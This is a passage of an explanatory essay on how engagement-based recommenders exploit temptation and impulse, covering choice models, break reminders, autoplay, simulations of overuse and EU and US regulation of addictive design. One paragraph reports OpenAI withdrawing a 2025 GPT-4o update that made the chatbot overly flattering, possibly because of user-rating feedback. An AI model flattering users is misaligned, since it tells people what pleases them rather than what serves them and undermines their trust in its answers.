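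Anwar and colleagues therefore try to maximise the enrichment that a user actually consumes. In their model, each item has an enrichment and a temptation, which can differ between users. The user chooses between the recommended items and one outside option, and takes whichever has the highest choice score:

choice score = w × enrichment + (1 − w) × temptation

The weight w measures how much she cares about enrichment when she chooses. Her ratings follow the same formula with a larger weight, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. The next table uses invented numbers for the kinds of options Anwar and colleagues discuss, with a weight of 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings.

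| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat clips | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |
| Gambling (outside option) | 1 | 7 | 5.5 | |
| Studying (outside option) | 9 | 2 | 3.75 | |

If the service shows her only one item, what she gains depends on what she would otherwise be doing.

| Recommendation | Enrichment if she would otherwise gamble | Enrichment if she would otherwise study |
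|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 1 (she gambles) | 9 (she studies) |
| Popular science | 6 | 6 |
| Cat clips | 2 | 2 |

When the alternative is gambling, popular science is the best recommendation, although it ranks second both by choices and by ratings. The documentary is worth more, but she would choose gambling over it. Even recommending the cat clips would be better for her than recommending the documentary, because she would watch them instead of gambling.

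When she would otherwise be studying, the service does best by recommending something that won't tempt her. She skips the documentary and studies, whereas popular science would have kept her from studying. Anwar and colleagues add that the service could instead recommend nothing.

The service usually doesn't know what the alternative is, so it has to work with probabilities. If she would study with probability s and gamble with probability 1 − s, the documentary leads to an expected enrichment of 1 + 8s, compared with 6 for popular science. The documentary is better only if s is above 0.625.

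Anwar and colleagues prove that a "locally greedy" rule, which chooses the item with the highest expected enrichment in each round, is the best plan over many rounds if the service knows everything except which outside option the user will have. The proof works by swapping the order of recommendations. In the model, today's recommendation affects tomorrow only by using up an item, so a plan that starts with a lower-ranked item can never do better than one that starts with the best. The proof would not cover a user who forms habits or develops new tastes, because today's item would then change what is best for her tomorrow.

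### How a tempting item crowds out a better one

Suppose the service recommends popular science and adds cat clips as a second choice. The user picks the clips, and her enrichment falls from 6 to 2. Under the revealed-preference assumption this could not happen, because she would ignore an option that was worse for her. In this model, a list of recommendations has the same effect as showing only the item with the highest choice score. The damage has no limit, because an item can be tempting enough to be chosen however harmful it is.

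This creates a problem for services that are still learning what a user likes. They usually show her a varied selection and observe what she picks, but a larger selection is more likely to contain something that draws her away from better items. The service has to weigh the information it would gain from a larger selection against the chance that she would choose something worse.

The model applies best to services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose one item from several. Anwar and colleagues consider it less suitable for social media feeds, where reading a post takes almost no time and showing it nearly guarantees that the user will consume it. Their model describes which items a person picks, while the session model describes how long she stays.

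They compare their approach to "libertarian paternalism", which means guiding people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. But they argue that the system imposes no values of its own, because it follows the preferences that temptation obscures. They suggest letting users choose at the start between this system and an ordinary engagement ranking. The system would then be based on the user's own decision, like a time limit she sets herself. It would still need a lot of information about her life outside the app, and a company that sells advertising would have little reason to encourage her to leave the app and read a book.

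### Estimating the two quantities

A service doesn't observe enrichment or temptation directly, but it can sometimes work them out by comparing choices with ratings. The documentary has a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 6.5. The choice score gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75, and the rating score swaps these weights. The two scores therefore add up to enrichment plus temptation, which is 10. The rating score minus the choice score is 3, which is half of enrichment minus temptation, so enrichment is 8 and temptation is 2.

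This calculation works only if the weights differ and the analyst knows them. In practice, the service has to estimate them along with everything else. Anwar and colleagues do this by describing each user and item with a few numbers and searching for those that best fit the records of what people saw, picked and rated. The service must also detect when a user chose an outside option and know how enriching these options are on average, which it might learn from a short survey.

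Their estimation method assumes that the enrichment of outside options is unrelated to how strongly they attract the user, which could cause serious errors. In the example, the more attractive option, gambling, is worthless, and the less attractive one, studying, is valuable. Suppose that each is equally likely to be her alternative, and that the service is considering a history programme with an enrichment of 7 and a temptation of 4. Its choice score is 4.75, so she would watch it instead of studying but not instead of gambling. Her enrichment would be 7 when the alternative is studying and 1 when it is gambling, or 4 on average. The estimation formula would instead average the programme's 7 with 5, the mean enrichment of the outside options, and arrive at 6. It would rate the programme as highly as popular science, even though the programme takes her away only from studying, the better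 of her two alternatives.

Anwar and colleagues tested their rule on 1,000 simulated users with 250 items and 100 outside options. Users first chose from random recommendations for 25 rounds, then from one algorithm's recommendations for 50 rounds. The researchers compared their rule with rankings by enrichment, temptation, ratings and clicks. Their rule gave users the most enrichment in every scenario they reported, including those where it had to estimate unknown quantities from past behaviour.

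Among the other rankings, those by clicks and temptation surprisingly did better than those by ratings and enrichment when the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the outside options. They kept users away from worse activities, as the cat clips do in the example. When the platform's items were the more tempting ones, ordinary rankings did harm by keeping people from something better. Whether an engagement ranking is good for someone can therefore depend on what she would do without it.

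The researchers also used MovieLens, which has 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens records what people rated but not which films a service recommended to them or which they picked, so the researchers had to construct these data. They took 25 ratings from each person in a sample and treated each as a choice. They used a ratings-based recommender to generate the films that the person might have seen alongside it. If the person had rated a film outside the sample, the researchers counted that as an outside option.

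From these constructed choices, Anwar and colleagues estimated how tempting each film was, assuming that ratings reflect enrichment alone. They then took these estimates as true and simulated 50 further rounds. Their rule again did better than rankings by ratings or clicks, which they describe as proof that it works for real users and items. That claim is too strong because, although the ratings are real, the choices in the test came from the researchers' own model, and their theorem already shows that the rule is optimal when people behave as the model assumes. The outside options were also other films, which are very different from sleep or work. A convincing test would use the rule to make recommendations to real people and ask them later what they had gained, both on and off the service.

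### Popular items and niche items

Engagement can also mislead without temptation, because it does not show how much users value what they pick. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* illustrates this with its model of popular and niche content, in which the service shows two items at a time. A popular item is worth 1 on average to everyone. If a fraction p of users are fans of a niche item, it is worth (1 − p)/p to each fan and −1 to everyone else. If 1% of users are fans, the item is worth 99 to each of them. The outside option is worth 0 on average, and random variation means that people do not always make the same choice.

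A user offered two popular items picks one of them about 84% of the time. If the service replaces one with a niche item, users who aren't fans of the niche item pick something only 76% of the time. So when fans are rare enough, a service that maximises engagement shows only popular items and never finds out who the fans are. The alternative policy starts with one item of each kind and switches to two popular items once a user's choices suggest that she isn't a fan. The table compares this policy with showing only popular items. The discount factor is the weight the service gives the future relative to the present, from 0 for no weight to nearly 1 for almost equal weight.

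| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient service loses almost no engagement, because it stops showing niche items to people who don't want them. Utility rises by more than half, but nearly all of the increase goes to the fans. By assumption, each fan gains more when fans are rarer. If 1% of users were fans and valued niche items at 5 instead of 99, average utility would rise by only about 2%. Engagement can therefore hide a large loss of utility, but the size of that loss on a real service depends on how strongly people feel about niche content.

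The anchor method has a similar limitation, as *The Fault in Our Recommendations* points out. It estimates the probability that a user values an item, not how much the user values it. A ranking based on that probability could still put something nearly everyone mildly likes above something a few people love.

The two models have conflicting implications for variety. If people choose what is best for them, adding an unfamiliar item to the list does little harm and may reveal a strong interest, but if they choose by temptation, they may pick that item over a better one. A service could get the benefit of variety with less of this risk by experimenting mainly with items that it expects to be valuable but not very tempting. A niche documentary is a safer experiment than a new kind of cat clip, since a user who isn't interested in the documentary will probably ignore it.

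A service that infers one person's preferences from those of others can also miss niche tastes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models a recommender that summarises everyone's tastes in a few broad patterns. If it has learned too little, it keeps the patterns that account for most of the data and loses those of small groups, whose members then get popular items. Users can counteract this if enough of them deliberately engage with a niche item they would not have chosen for themselves.

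The researchers simulated such a campaign with records from the book site Goodreads. They altered the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, so that these readers appeared to support ten niche titles. After training on the altered records, a recommender made better suggestions to the readers who wanted those titles, with very little effect on its overall accuracy.

In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, Fedorova and colleagues found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. This makes engagement harder to interpret, because a like from one of these users may reflect neither impulse nor personal taste. Negative signals are also harder to interpret, since some people report posts to make them less visible to others.

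### When explicit feedback is impulsive

A person can tap a like button as impulsively as she opens the next video, although services often treat likes, ratings and survey answers as more reliable than viewing time because users provide them on purpose. In the model of Anwar and colleagues, temptation can therefore influence ratings as well as choices. In the earlier example, the cat clips have a rating score of 3.75 although their enrichment is only 2. A repair video with an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 3 would get the same rating score, so a service that ranked by rating score alone would treat the two as equally good.

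If people rated items as impulsively as they chose them, ratings would add no information. Ratings and choices would both give the documentary a score of 3.5, and the service could not separate the documentary's enrichment from its temptation. The method needs feedback that people give more reflectively than they choose.

There is some evidence that people judge content differently after viewing it. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". But Bakhshi and colleagues ask their question straight after the video, when its temptation may still affect the viewer's answer. A service could estimate this effect by asking a random half of respondents immediately and the rest the next day. If the delay lowered ratings more for cat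 clips than for documentaries, impulse probably had more influence on the immediate answers.

A similar problem has affected chatbots, which companies also train on human preferences. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained the following month that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In tests, a small number of users had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Because OpenAI had made several changes at once, its account doesn't show how much of the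 flattery came from the ratings. But the ratings could plausibly have contributed, because someone may enjoy a compliment enough to reward it and still not want an assistant that flatters her.

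## Designing points at which people can stop

Once ranking has chosen the items a user sees, the interface determines how easily she can leave. Even well-chosen items can keep her too long if each one starts before she has decided whether she wants it. Kleinberg and colleagues describe interface features with the same three quantities they use for content: moreishness, span and value. A feature's effect therefore depends on what the service is showing, and people's responses to the feature can provide evidence about the content.

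### Breaks, autoplay and embedded posts

Some platforms let people insert break reminders into their own feeds. In the session model, a break card is an item with no value and no moreishness, so system 2 can always act after it. Its span is 1 because it does nothing to satisfy what the user came for. Suppose a service replaces one item in ten with a break card, W is 1, and the ordinary content has a span of 0.5 and a value of 3. The table applies the averaging rule for mixed feeds.

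| Content | Session length without breaks | With breaks | Net utility without breaks | With breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very moreish (p = 0.8) | 6 | 4.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Barely moreish (p = 0.1) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Adding the cards gives the first feed some value to the user, where it had none before, and makes the second feed slightly less valuable. Sessions on the second feed get longer only because the cards count as items.

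The averaging rule slightly overstates the benefit of the cards. A user's interest never runs out on a card, so the last item she wants is always ordinary content, with its full moreishness of 0.8. Correcting for this gives the very moreish feed sessions of about 5.1 items and a net utility of about 0.9. On the other hand, the model understates the benefit of the cards by assuming that a card takes as long as a video. If the cards took no time, the barely moreish feed would be worth about 3.9 with or without them. A real card takes a second or two, so the main drawback of showing one to a contented viewer is probably annoyance, which the model leaves out.

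An operator can also use the share of cards at which people leave to estimate how much of the feed they consume on impulse. This works because a user who is still interested carries on at a card, while one who is continuing on impulse leaves. On the very moreish feed, she would leave at a little over half of the cards she sees, compared with about one in twenty on the other feed. The estimate will be too high if a card also prompts contented people to leave, as the end of a chapter might.

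Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest tracking how many people choose to use breaks. If more people add break reminders to their feeds as a platform optimises for engagement, the platform is probably increasing engagement in ways that leave users worse off. The operator would first have to rule out other explanations, such as a news story about the feature or a more prominent button.

Autoplay has the opposite effect to a break because it starts the next video before system 2 has regained control. This raises moreishness without any change to the videos. If autoplay halves the chance that a user can leave after each video, that chance falls from 0.8 to 0.4 for science videos with a moreishness of 0.2, and the impulsive phase grows from 0.25 videos to 1.5. For celebrity gossip with a moreishness of 0.6, the chance falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the impulsive phase grows from 1.5 videos to 4. Autoplay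 therefore adds twice as many unwanted gossip videos as science videos.

An operator could reason backwards from this. If turning on autoplay increases viewing of gossip much more than viewing of science, gossip is probably more moreish, assuming autoplay works the same way on both. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that such inferences need some prior idea of what a feature does to users and cannot come from the data alone.

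When a friend sends an embedded video through a messaging app, the user starts watching the platform's content before system 2 can decide whether to visit. In the earlier example with a moreishness of 0.9, a visit was worth −5, so the user would never open the app herself, but once the friend's video has started she stays for 11 items on average. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if much of the traffic for one kind of content arrives this way, that content may be very moreish. But people also share repair guides and train times, so it would help to check whether recipients go on to other items after the one they were sent. An operator that infers value from return visits should exclude these visits, since the user did not choose to make them.

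### How many options to show

With autoplay off, YouTube stops after each video and waits for the viewer to pick another from a set of suggestions. Having to choose interrupts impulse, but the thumbnails can trigger it again. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that YouTube with autoplay on keeps impulse going in two ways, by removing the forced choice and by still displaying the thumbnails.

They extend their model to ask how many suggestions a service should show. The user scans the suggestions in random order and picks the first one that appeals to system 1. If none does, system 2 either picks the most valuable one or leaves. More suggestions improve the best option available, but they also raise the chance that at least one appeals to system 1. If each does so with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^d for d suggestions.

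Suppose the user wants just one video and W is 1. Each suggestion has a 10% chance of triggering impulse and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4 to her, values that Kleinberg and colleagues also use. Their formulas then give these results.

| Suggestions | Chance that one triggers impulse | Videos watched | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 27% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 41% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
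| 10 | 65% | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 69% | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

Three suggestions are best for her. The chance that at least one of them is worth 4 is already 87.5%, so adding more would mainly increase temptation. An A/B test that measured viewing would favour ten, the largest number at which she still visits.

Engagement tests can also recommend too few suggestions, as an example from Kleinberg and colleagues shows. Each suggestion is worth either 1.011 or 1.05 and has only a 1% chance of triggering impulse. With one suggestion, the user always watches. With two, the risk of getting stuck is slightly greater, so a video worth 1.011 no longer justifies starting, and when both suggestions are poor she usually leaves without watching anything. Average viewing falls from 1.01 videos to 0.77, but her net utility rises from 0.020 to 0.022 because she more often finds the better video. An engagement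 test would therefore choose one suggestion, even though she is better off with two. The gain is tiny and the numbers are contrived, but the example rules out a simple correction such as always showing fewer options than the test recommends.

The content of suggestions also matters. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a platform for running video recommendation experiments and tests it in a user study with 1,000 popular short videos from five categories. The researchers kept the feed, the videos and the interface the same and changed only how the system chose the suggestions on the page where people watched a video. When it suggested similar videos, people watched more videos per session and spent longer on each page. Total watch time rose the most in relative terms. All of these measures are behavioural, so they cannot distinguish between similar videos suiting people better and being harder to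 stop watching.

### Learning when to suggest a break

Most reminders follow a schedule that the user sets by hand. Saig and Rosenfeld, in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, instead learn from data how often to interrupt each person. They use ecologists' equations for predators and prey, treating visits as the predators and the user's interest as the prey. Frequent visits use up interest, and when interest runs low, visits fall until it recovers. A break skips a recommendation now so that interest can recover sooner.

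Let b be the share of recommendations that the service replaces with breaks. In the long run, the user's visit rate settles at

(γ/δ) × 1/(1 − b) × (1 − (α/β)/(1 − b))

where γ is how fast interest recovers, δ is how fast visits deplete it, α is how fast the habit of visiting fades by itself, and β is how strongly good recommendations reinforce it. If this expression is negative, the user eventually stops visiting. The best share of breaks is 1 − 2α/β, or zero if that is negative.

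When α/β is 0.25, for example, the formula replaces half of all recommendations with breaks, and the visit rate rises from 0.75 to 1 in units of γ/δ. When α/β is 0.4, it replaces a fifth, and the rate rises only from 0.6 to 0.625. At 0.5 or above, breaks do not help. So the people whom recommendations draw back most strongly should get the most breaks.

An operator does not know these quantities for each user, so it first tries a few break rates on small groups and trains a model to predict how often each user would visit at each rate. It then fits the curve to those predictions and reads off the best rate. Saig and Rosenfeld tested this on simulated behaviour built from a million MovieLens film ratings, trying rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. Their method raised long-term engagement by 5.98% compared with no breaks. It beat the best of the rates already tried by 2.05%, and it beat a cruder rule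 by 5.74%. That rule interrupts people once their consumption passes a fixed threshold, and the comparison used the best threshold chosen in hindsight. A slightly stricter threshold led to less engagement than having no breaks.

Saig and Rosenfeld present breaks as a way to protect well-being, but their method maximises the number of interactions. It suggests a break only when the break is predicted to increase the user's consumption in the long run. In the earlier example, break cards on the very moreish feed shortened sessions and made them worth having. A service that kept only the breaks that increased engagement could discard those cards. The method would be more useful for protecting well-being if the operator fitted the curve to users' answers about whether their visits had been worthwhile, though this would require many more answers than services usually collect.

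### Simulated users who overuse

Three simulations from 2025 and 2026 model overuse directly. In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, each simulated user chooses partly by habit, repeating whatever has been rewarding, and partly by planning, working out where each action leads. A user counts as addicted if she fails to follow the best long-run policy. Fewer users became addicted when planning had more weight. The recommender learned only what users accepted, but it found the most rewarding of its four items and drew users towards addiction with it. When the researchers made the healthy state impossible to reach, so that users could not learn about it, many more became addicted, including those who gave planning half the weight. If real people are similar, a break will do little for someone who is no longer aware of what else she could be doing.

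Unlike that study, *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) tests a recommender meant to reduce the problem. One module gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when she rejects it. A second gains a point when she avoids content and loses one when she uses the service for a long time. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

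When the recommender optimized only for engagement, most users who found most content addictive became addicted, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left. Adding the second module made use more balanced, but many people then left altogether. Updating both modules after each user response worked best. Livella and colleagues report that this substantially reduced addiction without sacrificing engagement, and that it still worked with 16 items instead of 4. They give no effect sizes in the text, and some addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

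The second module penalises every long session, whether or not the user is glad of it. That makes sense in the simulation, which is designed so that prolonged use can lead to harmful after-effects. On a real service, it would also push away people who open a music app for a long, relaxing evening.

Xu and colleagues tested variety as a remedy. They trained a language model to predict how long people would watch each video, then reordered the videos in each session so that less popular categories came earlier. The pull of the videos then peaked at about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and the estimated effect of earlier watching changed from positive to negative. They conclude that variety breaks up addictive patterns.

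But they infer pull from clicks and viewing, so this measure would also fall if people liked the reordered videos less. Their explanation is not entirely settled either, because they say that similar videos prolong engagement, which fits the *WatchLens* result, but also that similarity is a main cause of fatigue. Both could be true at different points in a session, in which case the effect of variety would depend on its timing. The simulator predicts when people will stop, so a service can use it to help them leave or to keep them watching. Xu and colleagues say that a company could use it to keep adult users coming back without tiring them out.

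### What people do with the tools

Real users can ignore a tool, switch it off or find a way round it. In October 2024, NPR reported on internal TikTok documents about one such tool, a prompt that by default asked teenagers to stop after an hour in the app. They could dismiss it and carry on. In the company's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107.

Limits that people choose for themselves seem to work better. In the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most participants kept theirs for months, although many postponed them at times. The two results are not directly comparable, because those participants were adults who had joined a study and received guidance on setting limits. Still, a limit set the day before reflects a system 2 decision made in advance, while a default prompt relies on the user deciding to stop in the moment.

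Removing a feature gives users less to dismiss. In an experiment by Schaffner and colleagues with 76 American Netflix users, turning off autoplay reduced daily viewing and session length. Participants were divided on whether autoplay did them more harm than good, as one would expect if some used it to watch what they had already planned to watch.

In 2020, Lyngs and colleagues published a six-week experiment with 58 university students who used Facebook. For the middle two weeks, one group saw reminders of what they had come to do, one group had no news feed, and a control group got only a white background. Both the reminders and removing the feed helped students stay on task. But students often found the reminders annoying, and some without a feed worried about missing information. Removing a feed takes away things people want as well as things they can't stop looking at.

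Controls that change the content of a feed don't add stopping points to a session, and Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use them. They may also have little effect if the ranking gives them a low weight. If a user presses "not interested" on ten videos about dieting but watches the eleventh to the end, a system that gives viewing time more weight than the button will go on showing her dieting videos. Instructions that users write in their own words, such as "no dieting videos, and nothing that autoplays after ten", could express a considered preference more exactly than any button, but they would fail in the same way unless the ranking gave them priority.

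### The law on addictive design

The European Commission has made this complaint about TikTok. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, announces preliminary findings that the feed breaks the EU's Digital Services Act. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something, so the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed. It also found that TikTok's efforts to vary its recommendations do not sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos, including videos about mental health struggles and body image.

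Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 of the Act requires a platform to assess the risks its design creates, and that Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Act does not ban particular features. The measures the Commission suggests to TikTok are to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly.

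Dropping viewing time would remove the signal that most directly rewards overlong sessions. But recommendations would still rest on the assumption that people's actions show what they want, even though likes can be impulsive too. Dropping it would also discard some useful evidence, such as whether someone abandoned a video at once or watched it with interest. Giving explicit refusals priority over viewing time would address the Commission's complaint about the button more directly.

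In earlier findings on stopping, from February 2026, the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that constantly rewarding users with new content can put them into "autopilot mode", a state close to the impulsive phase of the session model. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false". It has also rejected the November findings, saying that they distort how its platform works and that it gives users direct control over what they see.

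The Commission's findings against TikTok are still preliminary. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, a Czech news report, says they were issued in February on addictive design, in July on the protection of minors and in November on the feed. TikTok can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the European Board for Digital Services will give its opinion. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Isola notes that the findings also have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) argues that case-by-case enforcement is not enough and calls for binding rules on design.

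The Commission has already published more specific advice on minors. Its July 2025 guidelines recommend that services turn off autoplay for minors by default and rely more on what minors say they want than on what they do. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a service complies with the Act.

American states have mostly regulated how feeds are ranked. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, both passed in 2024, require a parent's consent before a service can use a minor's personal data to rank their feed. In September 2025, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court declined to block California's feed restriction at that stage of the case, but blocked a rule on displaying like counts. Because these restrictions target personalisation, a chronological feed of followed accounts can still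 scroll without end. They also let a parent decide whether a teenager gets a personalised feed, but give a teenager who wants to stop scrolling no new way to do so.
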